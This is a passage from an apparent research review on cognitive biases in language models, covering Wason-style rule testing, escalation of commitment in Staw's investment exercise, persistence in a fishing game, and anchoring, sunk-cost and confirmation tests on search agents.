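Jhaveri and colleagues interpret the mathematics result as a reduction in something like confirmation bias, since a model that repeats its old reasoning is failing to consider alternatives. But the model does not choose any evidence in this task, and it has already been told that its answer is wrong. They also did not report results for a model trained on ordinary runs of the number game, so the gain could come from practice at long tasks with feedback. The result does not show whether an instruction to seek counter-evidence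 helps an agent that searches documents.

### When testing expected successes makes sense

Klayman and Ha object to treating it as a sign of bias when people test cases they expect to fit their guess. They call this habit the *positive test strategy* and show that its value depends on how the guess, such as "increasing by 2", relates to the true rule.

| True rule | Relation to the guess | Tests that can prove the guess wrong |
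|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Guess is too narrow | Only incompatible ones, such as 2-4-7 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Guess is too broad | Only compatible ones, such as 1-3-5 |
| Three even numbers | The two overlap | Either kind, such as 1-3-5 or 4-6-2 |

Wason chose a very broad rule and a starting triple that suggests narrower ones, so his students were nearly always in the situation described in the first row. In the second row's situation, a student who followed the advice to test triples that don't fit their guess would never find the mistake. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish tests of cases that people expect not to fit from tests that are likely to prove them wrong. Good reasoning requires the second kind of test, but the ratio measures only the first.

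Outside the laboratory, positive tests are often the better way to find a mistake. Suppose 10% of people have a disease and a doctor's rule picks out 10% of people as likely cases, half of whom have it. If the doctor examines someone the rule picks out, there is a 50% chance of finding a mistake. The rule misses the other half of the people with the disease, who make up 5% of the population. They are among the 90% it doesn't pick, so examining someone from that group reveals a mistake only about 6% of the time. The same reasoning applies whenever the thing to be explained is uncommon and the guess picks out about as many cases as there are.

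Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. However, some are narrow, such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". If the model guesses "descending" when the hidden rule is one of these, a compatible test is very likely to expose the error.

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) compared the model's guess with the rule at every turn, using words instead of numbers. The model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to work out that the rule is "animals". Another model classified each guess as too narrow, too broad, partly overlapping, unrelated or correct. For 11 of the 12 models, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns. When a guess is too narrow, only testing examples that don't fit the guess can help.

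This made it possible to count how often a test proved the guess wrong, which ranged from 18% of tests for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for gpt-oss-20B. Models that relied more on positive tests tended to refute their guesses less often (a rank correlation of −0.94) and to solve fewer games (−0.78). Counting incompatible tests is therefore a good shortcut in this game, because the researchers deliberately drew the examples from a narrower category than the hidden rule. The shortcut may fail in a task where guesses tend to be too broad.

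### How much a test can teach

The *information gain* of a test, a measure from information theory, does not depend on the current guess. It is the uncertainty about the rule before the test minus the average uncertainty after it. When *n* rules are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits, so it is 2 bits for four rules.

Suppose we see 2-4-6 and consider four rules equally likely: increasing, increasing by 2, all even, and all positive. Our current guess is "increasing by 2".

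| Test | Increasing | Increasing by 2 | All even | All positive | Information gain | Test and guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 bits | Compatible |
| 5, 3, −1 | No | No | No | No | 0 bits | Incompatible |
| 1, 3, 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.81 bits | Compatible |
| 2, 4, 8 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.81 bits | Incompatible |
| −3, −1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1 bit | Compatible |
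| 6, 4, 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 1 bit | Incompatible |

When all four rules predict the same answer, that answer eliminates none of them. If the rules split evenly, two remain whichever answer comes back, so uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1. If they split three to one, three rules remain with probability 3/4 and one remains with probability 1/4. The average remaining uncertainty is then 3/4 × log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits, so the average gain is 0.81 bits.

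In the table, each level of information gain appears once with a compatible test and once with an incompatible one. A model that proposed only the compatible tests would have a ratio of 0, yet it could learn just as much from each test as a model that proposed only the incompatible ones. A model that has considered several rules in its reasoning can choose a test that distinguishes between them, even if the test fits the rule it states as its guess. This may be how thinking mode raises success while lowering the ratio, but Jhaveri and colleagues did not check for it.

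Real testers rarely have a complete list of possible rules. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, show that positive testing works best in this situation. They assume that most plausible rules are sparse, meaning that each fits fewer than half of all possible cases. A randomly chosen triple would then fail to fit most rules, so the split between "yes" and "no" predictions would be far from even. Choosing a triple that fits the rules the tester has in mind adds some "yes" predictions and brings the split closer to even. Navarro and Perfors note that earlier arguments for positive testing, including Oaksford and Chater's from 1994, also rely on sparsity.

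In *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, Austerweil and Griffiths (2011) prove that if each hypothesis predicts exactly one next event in a sequence, testing the predicted event is optimal, both for gaining information and for proving the current hypothesis wrong. The proof doesn't cover Wason's task, because his rules allow many different triples.

The advantage that Navarro and Perfors describe disappears once the tester has every remaining rule in mind, because the tester can then look directly for a test that splits those rules evenly. Jhaveri and colleagues came close to this situation in a follow-up experiment, in which they gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. Identifying one rule out of 12 takes 3.58 bits of information, and four tests can supply at most 4 bits, so the models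 had little room for uninformative tests.

The ratio still correlated with success in this experiment, but only moderately (0.34). Think-in-Opposites raised the ratio from 0.87 to 1.91 in Qwen3-14B and from 1.00 to 2.05 in Qwen3-32B. Success stayed at 79% in the 14B model and rose from 77% to 79% in the 32B model. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for the prompt to make much difference. Alternatively, the additional incompatible tests may have been no more informative than the compatible ones they replaced.

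A high ratio of incompatible to compatible triples can also come from very poor testing. Only nine of the 200 whole numbers from −99 to 100 are cubes, so if a model guesses that the rule is "all cube numbers", about 11,000 random triples will be incompatible with that guess for every one that is compatible. A model that proposed triples at random would therefore look almost free of confirmation bias, even though its tests would mostly show that random triples are not made up of cubes.

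The ratio therefore shows how often a model tests outside its stated guess, which is useful when guesses tend to be too narrow. No value of the ratio, including 1, is correct for every task, so it has no benchmark of rationality. It also does not show whether a model abandons a refuted guess, and failing to do so is a separate part of confirmation bias. The experiment with 12 rules could supply a benchmark, because the possible rules and their probabilities are known at the start. Researchers could compute the information gain of each test in those traces and compare it with that of the best test available at the time.

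## Investing again in a failing division

A decision-maker can stay on a course despite clear evidence that it is failing, and past spending is one possible reason. The best-known experiment on this is a business exercise that Barry Staw published in 1976. Researchers have since given versions of it to a language model.

### Staw's two decisions

In Staw's study, business students played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. They first put $10 million of research money into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions however they liked. Some students saw that the division they had funded first had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest saw the reverse.

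Staw also had some students make the first decision themselves, while others read that another executive had made it. Students gave a failing division far more money when they had chosen it themselves. This difference points to bias because who chose the division, unlike its results, is not evidence about its prospects. The amount alone proves little, because a failing division may need more money to recover.

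Later studies have not reliably found the effect. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave somewhat more to the division that was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. Unlike Staw's students, they were not asked to briefly justify their first choice, a step that could have made the students feel more committed to it. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, ran only the condition where escalation should be strongest, and found none. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. A model that doesn't escalate in this exercise may therefore be behaving much as people do.

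### The model as investor and as adviser

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran four versions of the exercise on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with 6,500 trials in total. The first version follows Staw's design, with 500 trials in each condition. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

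| Who made the first choice | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, the model gave about half a million dollars less to its own choice than to a predecessor's, the reverse of what Staw found. Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment". The term fits the drop from about $14 million to about $5 million, since the model was told to consider future earnings and the results are evidence about them. But an ideal investor with the same figures would give the same amount no matter who made the first choice, so the half-million difference, taken at face value, is a small bias against the model's own decisions.

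But the two conditions also differed in other ways. When the model had made the first choice, the prompt included a warning that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. The prompt about a predecessor described the model as a new hire, without that warning. The model also picked the first division itself in one condition, while it was picked at random in the other. If o4-mini nearly always picked Consumer Products, the comparison is partly between two divisions. Malberg and colleagues compared more closely matched conditions in their escalation test, which attributes the same past decision either to the model or to someone else. GPT-4o's score on that test was low but in the usual human direction.

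In the second version, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone and now had a plan for the $20 million. The table shows how often the model supported the plan.

| Results so far | Plan to reinvest in the same division | Plan to switch to the other division |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |

The model never endorsed putting more money into a failing division in these trials. Barkett and colleagues report that it supported escalation in 26% of them, but that figure counts every plan it endorsed, including plans to switch.

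The model never supported reinvesting in a failing division, but it also rejected nearly all plans to reinvest in a successful one. It mostly supported taking money out of a division that was doing well and mostly opposed taking it out of one that was doing badly. The same model did the opposite when it acted as an investor. If the "good" and "bad" labels were accidentally swapped, that could explain the figures for taking money out, but it would also mean that the model never supported reinvesting in a successful division. Barkett and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and without an explanation this version is poor evidence either way.

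### Pairs of agents

In the third version, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. In every trial, the first investment had gone badly. In 249 trials, one agent was a vice-president with sole authority and the other could only advise. In the other 251, the two agents were peers and decided together. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 46.2% of the hierarchical pairs and 99.2% of the peer pairs, and warn that agents that deliberate may amplify each other's biases.

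The paper doesn't define escalation for a pair, and readers can't tell from the published figures what was counted. A column that should give the average share of money for Consumer Products instead repeats the escalation rates, 0.462 and 0.992. The two groups are almost equal in size, so those averages would give an overall share of about 0.73. The published overall share is 0.487, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

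The pairs also tended to put most of their money into one division, with an average gap of $12.7 million, or a split of roughly $16.4 million to $3.6 million. The result for peers is striking if the scoring counted only money for the failing division as escalation. But if any lopsided split counted, the escalating pairs would include those that moved most of their money to the better division. The paper's discussion section adds to the confusion by describing the model's behaviour in the first three versions as rational.

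Even with a clear definition, the experiment would need more conditions. It had no trials after good results and none in which the pair had inherited someone else's choice. The difference between 46% and 99% could show that peers settle on a different split from a vice-president with an adviser, but without those controls it can't show that the earlier investment caused the difference.

### An executive with a stake in the division

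The fourth version omits the first decision. The prompt casts the model as a vice-president of finance who has championed one division for over twenty years. That division has been declining while another gains momentum. The executive is going through a divorce, has a child's college tuition to pay, and may lose their job and reputation. The model must divide $50 million between the two divisions. Across 2,000 trials, it gave the failing division an average of 68.95%, or about $34.5 million, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

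The executive also holds stock options that depend on the failing division. An option pays off if the division's value rises, and the holder can let it lapse if the value falls, so the executive may benefit from funding even a risky rescue. The rescue may be a bad use of the company's money, but the fault would then be self-interest rather than sunk-cost reasoning. The prompt also tells the model to weigh sunk costs, reputation and professional identity, so a model playing the part well might favour the old division without misjudging its prospects.

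Barkett and colleagues compare the average with an even split, which is not a benchmark of rationality for this decision. A useful control would keep the executive's biography but tie the options to the other division, or keep the options but give the executive no history with either division. Either control would show how much of the 69% depends on the executive's history.

The distribution of the answers is also odd. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least half of the answers were one of two exact values. If every answer in the two highest categories had been one of these values, the overall average would be about 69%, which matches the published figure. A model dividing $50 million freely would be more likely to choose round sums than $32.305 million (64.61%). The two values may come from a calculation with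 figures in the prompt, or from how a program read the answers. In either case, the 2,000 trials contain much less information than a sample of that size normally would.

The strong results for pairs and for the executive come only from o4-mini, and nobody seems to have repeated those experiments with another model. The nearest results come from tests of a single model deciding alone, such as Bose's. Those tests found little or no sunk-cost effect, as did the first version of the exercise, although Xiao and Yu did find the effect in most of the search agents to which they gave a record of dead ends at the start.

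### What continuing is worth from now on

Whether it is right to continue depends on the future costs and benefits of each option:

**value from now on = chance of success × worth of success − cost still to come**

Suppose a correct answer is worth 20 points to an agent's user, and the agent is partway through following one lead. Persisting has a 50% chance of success, with 4 points deducted for the remaining work, so its expected value is 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 points. Switching to a new lead has a 70% chance of success, with 12 points deducted, so its expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 12 = 2 points. The agent should therefore persist, and this remains the better choice unless its chance of success falls to 30%, at which point the two options are equal. The calculation does not include the steps the agent has already taken.

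This could easily look like sunk-cost reasoning, since the agent passes over a more promising lead for one it has already worked on. But the earlier work has left less to do on the first lead. If that lead also needed 12 points at the start, it was worth 0.5 × 20 − 12 = −2 then, and the agent should have begun with the other one. Once it has used 8 of those points, though, it should finish the first lead.

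Setbacks matter because they lower the chance of success. Suppose a certain kind of failed check is twice as likely on a dead-end lead as on a good one. One such failure lowers the chance of success from 50% to 33%. If the remaining work still subtracts 4 from the payoff, persisting is worth about 2.7, slightly more than switching, so the agent should persist. A second independent failure lowers the chance to 20% and the value of persisting to 0, so persisting would then be an error. If a coding agent's own checks show that a task is impossible, the chance is 0 and no further step is worth taking.

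To detect sunk-cost reasoning, researchers need to vary what has already been spent while keeping the chance of success, the value of success and the remaining cost fixed. Staw came close to this by comparing students who had chosen the failing division with students who had not, but the executive scenario was not designed this way.

### Defences of honouring past costs

Some philosophers reject the rule that only the future should count in a decision. Thomas Kelly, in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), argues that it can be reasonable to want past sacrifices not to have been in vain. Someone might finish a dead friend's book partly so that the friend's years of work come to something. The friend's work is already done, but its result still depends on whether someone finishes the book.

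One reply is that the forward-looking formula can already include this preference, because whether the earlier work leads to anything depends on the future. If the agent's user values making good on that work at an extra 3 points, success on the first lead is worth 23 points instead of 20. Persisting is then better than switching when the chance of success is above about 26%, rather than 30%. The preference can therefore justify slightly more persistence, but none when success is impossible, because the extra points depend on success.

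Ryan Doody argues in *The Sunk Cost 'Fallacy' Is Not a Fallacy* (2019) that it is not unreasonable to care how our choices look to others and to act on that concern, even if this sometimes means continuing a project because of what we have already put in. People who abandon a project reveal that their plans went wrong, which may make them seem less desirable as partners. Continuing can allow others to tell a more flattering story about them.

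A good reputation is also a future benefit, so the same reply applies. But an executive who funds a failing division to avoid admitting a mistake may protect their own reputation while the company loses money. Similarly, an agent that keeps pursuing a failed lead to look consistent doesn't help a user who wants the right answer, unless the user also asked for consistency.

McAfee and colleagues' argument that past spending can carry information applies more directly to agents. Suppose an agent is searching for a document that is certainly in one of ten folders, each equally likely. The chance that the next folder contains it rises from 10% at the start to 50% after eight empty folders, so past effort is a good reason to continue. If there was initially only a 50% chance that the document was in one of the ten folders, then after eight empty ones the chance that it is in either of the last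 two is about 17%. The next folder is still a slightly better bet than the first was, at about 8% compared with 5%, but the search as a whole has become much less promising.

Defenders of the standard rule can accept all of this. They would say that the eight empty folders matter because they change the probabilities, and that once the agent has updated those, the effort of opening the folders should have no further influence. Kelly and Doody would disagree, at least where people care about the effort itself or about how abandoning it would look. The task in an experiment on agents therefore has to specify what the user values and how likely each option is to succeed. Otherwise, an agent that persists may be acting on different assumptions from the researcher's.

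### Persistence against a computed optimum

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a fishing game that other researchers designed to study how people persist with goals. In each of 300 rounds, the player receives offers of crab, octopus and fish and accepts one. A net holds only one kind of animal, and switching to another kind empties it. A full net scores a point. The offers drift from round to round and sometimes jump, so the best choice can change while a net is half full.

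Suppose a player must fill a net with 33 units of either crab or fish. The net holds 20 units of crab, and the current offers are 2 crab or 6 fish. If the offers stay the same, finishing with crab takes seven more rounds and starting again with fish takes six, so the player should throw away the crab. With 26 crab in the net, finishing takes only four rounds, so the player should continue. The crab already in the net isn't a sunk cost in the strict sense, because it reduces the number of rounds needed to finish with crab.

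Molinaro and colleagues used a tree search, which works through possible future sequences of choices, to calculate how much a player would gain or lose by abandoning the current animal. They then found the gain or loss at which each player was equally likely to persist or switch. This indifference point is 0 for an optimal player, positive for one that persists too long and negative for one that switches too soon. They ran each model 40 times.

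| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

People persisted too long, and so did three of the models in the table. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was significantly more persistent than people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to imitate human choices, switched too soon. The researchers could not calculate an indifference point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it abandoned an animal only once in each of ten runs and never in the other thirty.

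The score also shows that models can be similarly persistent for different reasons. Qwen3 32B had nearly the same indifference point as Gemini 2.5 Pro but filled about five fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it did switch. Molinaro and colleagues attribute Qwen's persistence to generally poor play rather than to a bias it shares with people. Gemini may have matched people closely because the data from the human experiment were public and could have been in its training set.

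This is a better benchmark than an even split of $50 million, but it does not isolate the effect of past investment. A model may persist because it plans badly or because it tends to repeat its last move. The main experiment in the same study, a game of guessing potion recipes, gives some reason to suspect repetition. GPT-5.4, playing through a web browser, often chose the same potion and ingredients again whether or not they had worked, although repeating a wrong recipe could never succeed.

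A matched control could separate these explanations. Some rounds could start with a net that the program had partly filled, with the same contents and offers as a net the model had filled itself, so that continuing would be worth the same in both cases. If the model gave up the program's catch more readily than its own, past effort would be the likely cause of the difference.

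## Search agents given different starting points

Researchers can give the same search agent different starting points on the same task by having a program write the early part of the agent's record. Xiao and Yu of Amazon Web Services used this method to test for all three biases in one setting. They kept the question and the documents the same and changed the order of the first search results, the record of earlier work, or the user's initial guess.

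### Small worlds with labelled documents

Xiao and Yu wrote a program that generated 1,000 small fictional worlds. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. A question might ask who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The program invents the people and events, so a model cannot answer from memory.

The agent has two tools. A keyword search returns the titles and nine-word previews of up to three documents, and a reader opens one document in full. Calls to either tool count toward a shared limit of 3 in the anchoring test, 12 in the sunk-cost test and 8 in the confirmation test.

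When the program writes a document, it records in labels which answer the document supports and whether it belongs to a dead end. The researchers use these labels to classify every step of a trace without interpreting any text. A document labelled as counter-evidence counts as retrieved if a search returns it, and as opened if the agent then calls the reader on it. Only the final answer needs a judge, a language model from a different family that grades the answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal to choose.

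The ten models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol; Alibaba's Qwen3-Next; Z.AI's GLM-5; and MiniMax M2.5. Most comparisons cover 200 worlds per model.

### The order of the first results

In the anchoring test, the agent's first search returns one document that supports the right answer, one that supports a wrong answer, and one that supports neither. In the Stellenbrook world, the right document names Ines Ashdown as director and the wrong one names Maren Morrow. The two versions of the test differ only in which of these documents comes first.

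Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the researchers instead put all five relevant documents into the prompt and gave the models no tools, document order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Effect of order while searching (points) | Effect with all evidence supplied (points) | Refused to choose while searching |
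|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

Searching may make models more prone to anchoring, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. Three of the five documents in the prompt support the right answer and two support the wrong one, so a model can follow the majority. A searching agent that uses one call to search and two to read sees one document on each side. The model with all the evidence also gets full texts instead of previews, without using any calls to read them. The researchers shuffled the other four documents separately for each version, so more than the first document changed. A closer control would put the three documents from the first results page into the prompt in full, in both orders.

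Some of the zeros in the table also come from refusals, because a refusal isn't counted as a wrong answer. When given all the evidence, GLM-5 refused to choose in 140 of 200 worlds if the wrong document came first and in 127 if the right one did.

Other research gives some support to the idea that order matters little when a model has the passages in front of it. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that a passage's position in the prompt had only a marginal effect in realistic retrieval. They attribute this to search systems placing misleading passages near the top along with useful ones, so that a favourable position helps both. The small net effect on accuracy could therefore hide a strong pull in individual cases. Xiao and Yu always measured the pull toward the wrong answer, so their effects could not cancel in this way.

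Refusals also make GLM-5 look more resistant to document order than it is. When the wrong document came first, it chose an answer in only about 17 of 198 worlds, and the published figures imply that about 15 of those answers were wrong. It almost never chose the wrong answer when the right document came first. So the measured effect of order is small because GLM-5 seldom chose an answer, but when it did, it nearly always chose the one supported by the first document.

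Following the order of the documents may not be a mistake, since an agent that has read one document on each side may have no good reason to prefer either. In the Stellenbrook world, Haiku 4.5 read one document on each side, reported that the sources conflicted and refused to choose, which seems sensible. If an agent has to answer, taking the first document is no less accurate than tossing a coin. But the agent would be wrong to treat a document's position as evidence and become confident because of it. Search engines usually put more relevant pages first, but both documents here answer the question directly, and a more relevant page isn't necessarily more reliable.

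In the traces, the models reached the wrong answer in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs, and it never gave the wrong answer in those runs. In the other 142, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Opus 5 seems to stop reading too early, whereas Sol seems to read both sides and then favour the first. The comparison for Opus 5 doesn't establish that reading more prevented the error, because the runs in which it read more may have differed in other ways.

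An agent may also have seen part of a document it never opened. The nine-word previews in the Stellenbrook world end with "directed by Maren" and "directed by Ines", so an agent can notice the conflict without opening anything. An agent that skips a 17-word document after reading its first nine words misses much less than one that skips a long web page.

The scoring counted any answer that the judge marked incorrect and that contained the wrong candidate's full name as adopting that candidate, but some of these answers mentioned the name without choosing it. Removing the miscounted answers found in an audit lowers Opus 5's effect from 26 to 23 points. Fable 5 returned many empty responses, which left 135 usable pairs of runs. Its estimated effect is 9.6 points, but it could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 depending on what the missing answers would have been.

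The size of the effect also depends on the interface. In an earlier version, agents could exceed the limit of three calls by making several at once, and the program inserted a document at the top of the results instead of swapping two documents. The effect was 28 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Sol. In the final version, it was 7.6 points for GLM-5 and 45.5 for Sol, which reversed their order by how strongly they anchor.

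### Ten steps down a dead end

The sunk-cost test gives the agent a prefilled history of tool calls and results, which the researchers wrote but placed in the agent's own turns. In one task, the agent must find which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer, through the delegation that supplied the curator and then through the curator's biography. Another trail leads from the organizing committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a company called Meridian Analytics, but never connects to the answer.

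In the main condition, the history contains ten searches along the committee trail. The agent then gets a message that begins "Continue your investigation from where you left off", and still has its full 12 calls. Xiao and Yu count the agent as having switched strategy if at least one of its searches returns mostly documents from the productive trail.

The matched control has ten searches with the same number of results and almost the same length, but they return documents that have nothing to do with either trail. A third condition has no history. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history, so its total drop splits into two parts:

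**(100 − 87) + (87 − 23.5) = 13 + 63.5 = 76.5 points**

Having a long record at all accounts for 13 of the 76.5 points, and the content of the dead-end record accounts for the other 63.5. Without the neutral history, a researcher would have attributed all 76.5 points to the dead end.

Qwen3-Next was unusual. The other eight models tested switched every time with the neutral history. The dead-end history lowered switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them and had no effect on MiniMax. Most models therefore nearly always switched to the productive trail, even after ten wasted steps. Fable 5 is missing from this comparison because its safety layer blocks fabricated tool histories.

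*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of length and content in a similar way in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The researchers interrupted runs and inserted either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns of the same length, leaving the state of the household and the remaining number of actions unchanged. Inserting three failed actions a quarter of the way through lowered the success rate by 8.2 points, compared with 5.6 for three neutral turns. Across all versions of the test, failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral turns did.

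In that experiment, added length caused most of the drop in performance, while in the search worlds it barely lowered performance for any model except Qwen3-Next. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and finishing a household task is harder than making one search in the right direction. In both, though, a record of failure lowered performance by more than its length alone would explain.

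### Whether the dead end is a sunk cost

A dead-end history records leads as well as effort. After ten searches about the committee and Ilsa Kalvane, an agent has names to follow up and perhaps a company that looks like an answer, while the neutral history contains no leads. The control matches the dead-end history in length but not in how promising it looks, so the 63.5 points could come from the agent following plausible leads, regardless of how much work it has already done.

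Telling the agent to continue from where it left off may add to the effect. An agent with the dead-end history could take this to mean returning to the committee trail, while one with a neutral history has no particular trail to return to. Part of the drop in switching could simply be agents following the instruction.

The measure also counts an agent as not switching if it stops searching and answers at once. Such an agent searches too little, whereas sunk-cost reasoning would lead it to keep searching the dead end. Counting each agent's searches along the dead-end trail after the prefilled steps would distinguish the two.

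Agents often stopped early when they did the work themselves. In an exploratory version with no prefilled history, the search tool favoured the dead end for the agent's first five searches and then worked normally. Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 25 of 200 runs, but it switched in 24 of those. Opus 5 reached one in 199 runs and switched in 85% of them. Haiku 4.5 reached one in 76 of 196 runs and switched in about half of them. The runs that reached a normal search are not a random sample, so these rates cannot be compared directly with those for prefilled histories. Still, Qwen3-Next seems to have given up the search too soon rather than been reluctant to abandon an investment.

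If the effort itself mattered, an agent might be more attached to its own work than to someone else's, as Staw's students were. Xiao and Yu tested this by rewriting the dead-end steps as a list of notes and telling the agent that the notes were either its own work so far or a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any model. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when told the notes were someone else's, the opposite of what attachment to its own work would produce, but this could be chance.

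That result seems to conflict with the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. An agent may favor its own answers because they commit it to one option, yet be unaffected by who ran a list of searches, which doesn't commit it to any. The two experiments also used different models.

The lack of an ownership effect doesn't rule out sunk-cost reasoning either. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports eight experiments with 6,076 participants, in which people's choices also changed in response to costs that someone else had incurred. An agent could likewise be influenced by sunk costs that aren't its own.

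The models may also not have taken the "own" work to be theirs. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models trained as assistants continue their own text with more certainty than text by other models, and can report when someone has prefilled their response. The models they compared were older, and the effect was almost absent in the smallest ones. They also used ordinary replies, which have more style to recognise than a search query of three or four words. But a prefilled history may still test a model's attachment to its own work less well than a real one.

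Another explanation is that models continue whatever pattern is in their context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models become more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, beyond the effect of a long context, and that larger models are no less susceptible. Similarly, a model that has seen ten searches about the committee may produce an eleventh by continuing the pattern, which would look like persistence even though the model had not weighed its past effort.

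These alternatives would also explain why Bose found no sunk-cost effect when a prompt only mentioned an earlier investment. Unlike ten recorded searches, a sentence about past spending gives a model no lead to follow or pattern to continue. Bose suggests that the pride and anticipated regret behind human sunk-cost behaviour may also have no counterpart in a text-based test.

Researchers could isolate the effect of effort by comparing a history in which two searches find the committee, Kalvane and Meridian Analytics with one in which ten searches find the same three things. Xiao and Yu varied the length of the dead end, using two, five and ten steps, but the longer histories also contained more of the trail. Qwen3-Next's switching had already fallen sharply after two steps, even though two steps is a small investment.

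### A wrong guess from the user

In the confirmation test, one question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The user wrongly thinks it was Maren Corvane, but is not sure and asks the agent to check. Three documents support each candidate, but those for the right author are first-hand records from the time, while those for Corvane are later. An agent that reads both sets has a good reason to prefer the right author, so this test has a clearer benchmark than the anchoring test.

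The wrong guess lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six models. The next table shows each model's results from search to answer. Each pair of figures gives the percentage without the guess, then the percentage with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
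| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |

Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next had similar final scores, but their traces show that they failed at different steps. Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. When they did retrieve it, they nearly always opened it and seldom gave the wrong answer afterwards. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but did not open it. GLM-5 read it almost as often as before, but gave the wrong answer in a quarter of the runs where it did. The increase in wrong answers after reading the counter-evidence accounts for roughly 17 or 18 of the 21 points GLM-5 lost.

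MiniMax fits this pattern less well. With the guess, it opened counter-evidence 7 percentage points less often, and it answered wrongly in 45% of the runs in which it read that evidence. Without a guess, it still answered wrongly in 23% of such runs, so much of the 45% comes from ordinary difficulty with the question.

Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. They retrieved and opened counter-evidence about as often with the guess as without it, and almost never gave the wrong answer after reading it. Fable 5 is again excluded because it returned too many empty responses, in 63 of 200 runs without a guess and in 31 with the wrong one. Comparing its remaining answers could overstate or understate the guess's effect.

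Luna and Sol failed to retrieve the counter-evidence partly because their queries often contained the wrong candidate's name. The name appeared in 14% of Luna's queries without a guess and 79% with the guess. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%. The search tool matches keywords, so these queries tend to return documents that repeat the name, as in the bridge example. Xiao and Yu point out that they cannot separate this effect from a preference for supporting evidence. A search engine that matched by meaning might have returned the counter-evidence for the same queries.

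People also write biased queries. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people looking for health information often typed "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of "caffeine health effects", without recognising the bias.

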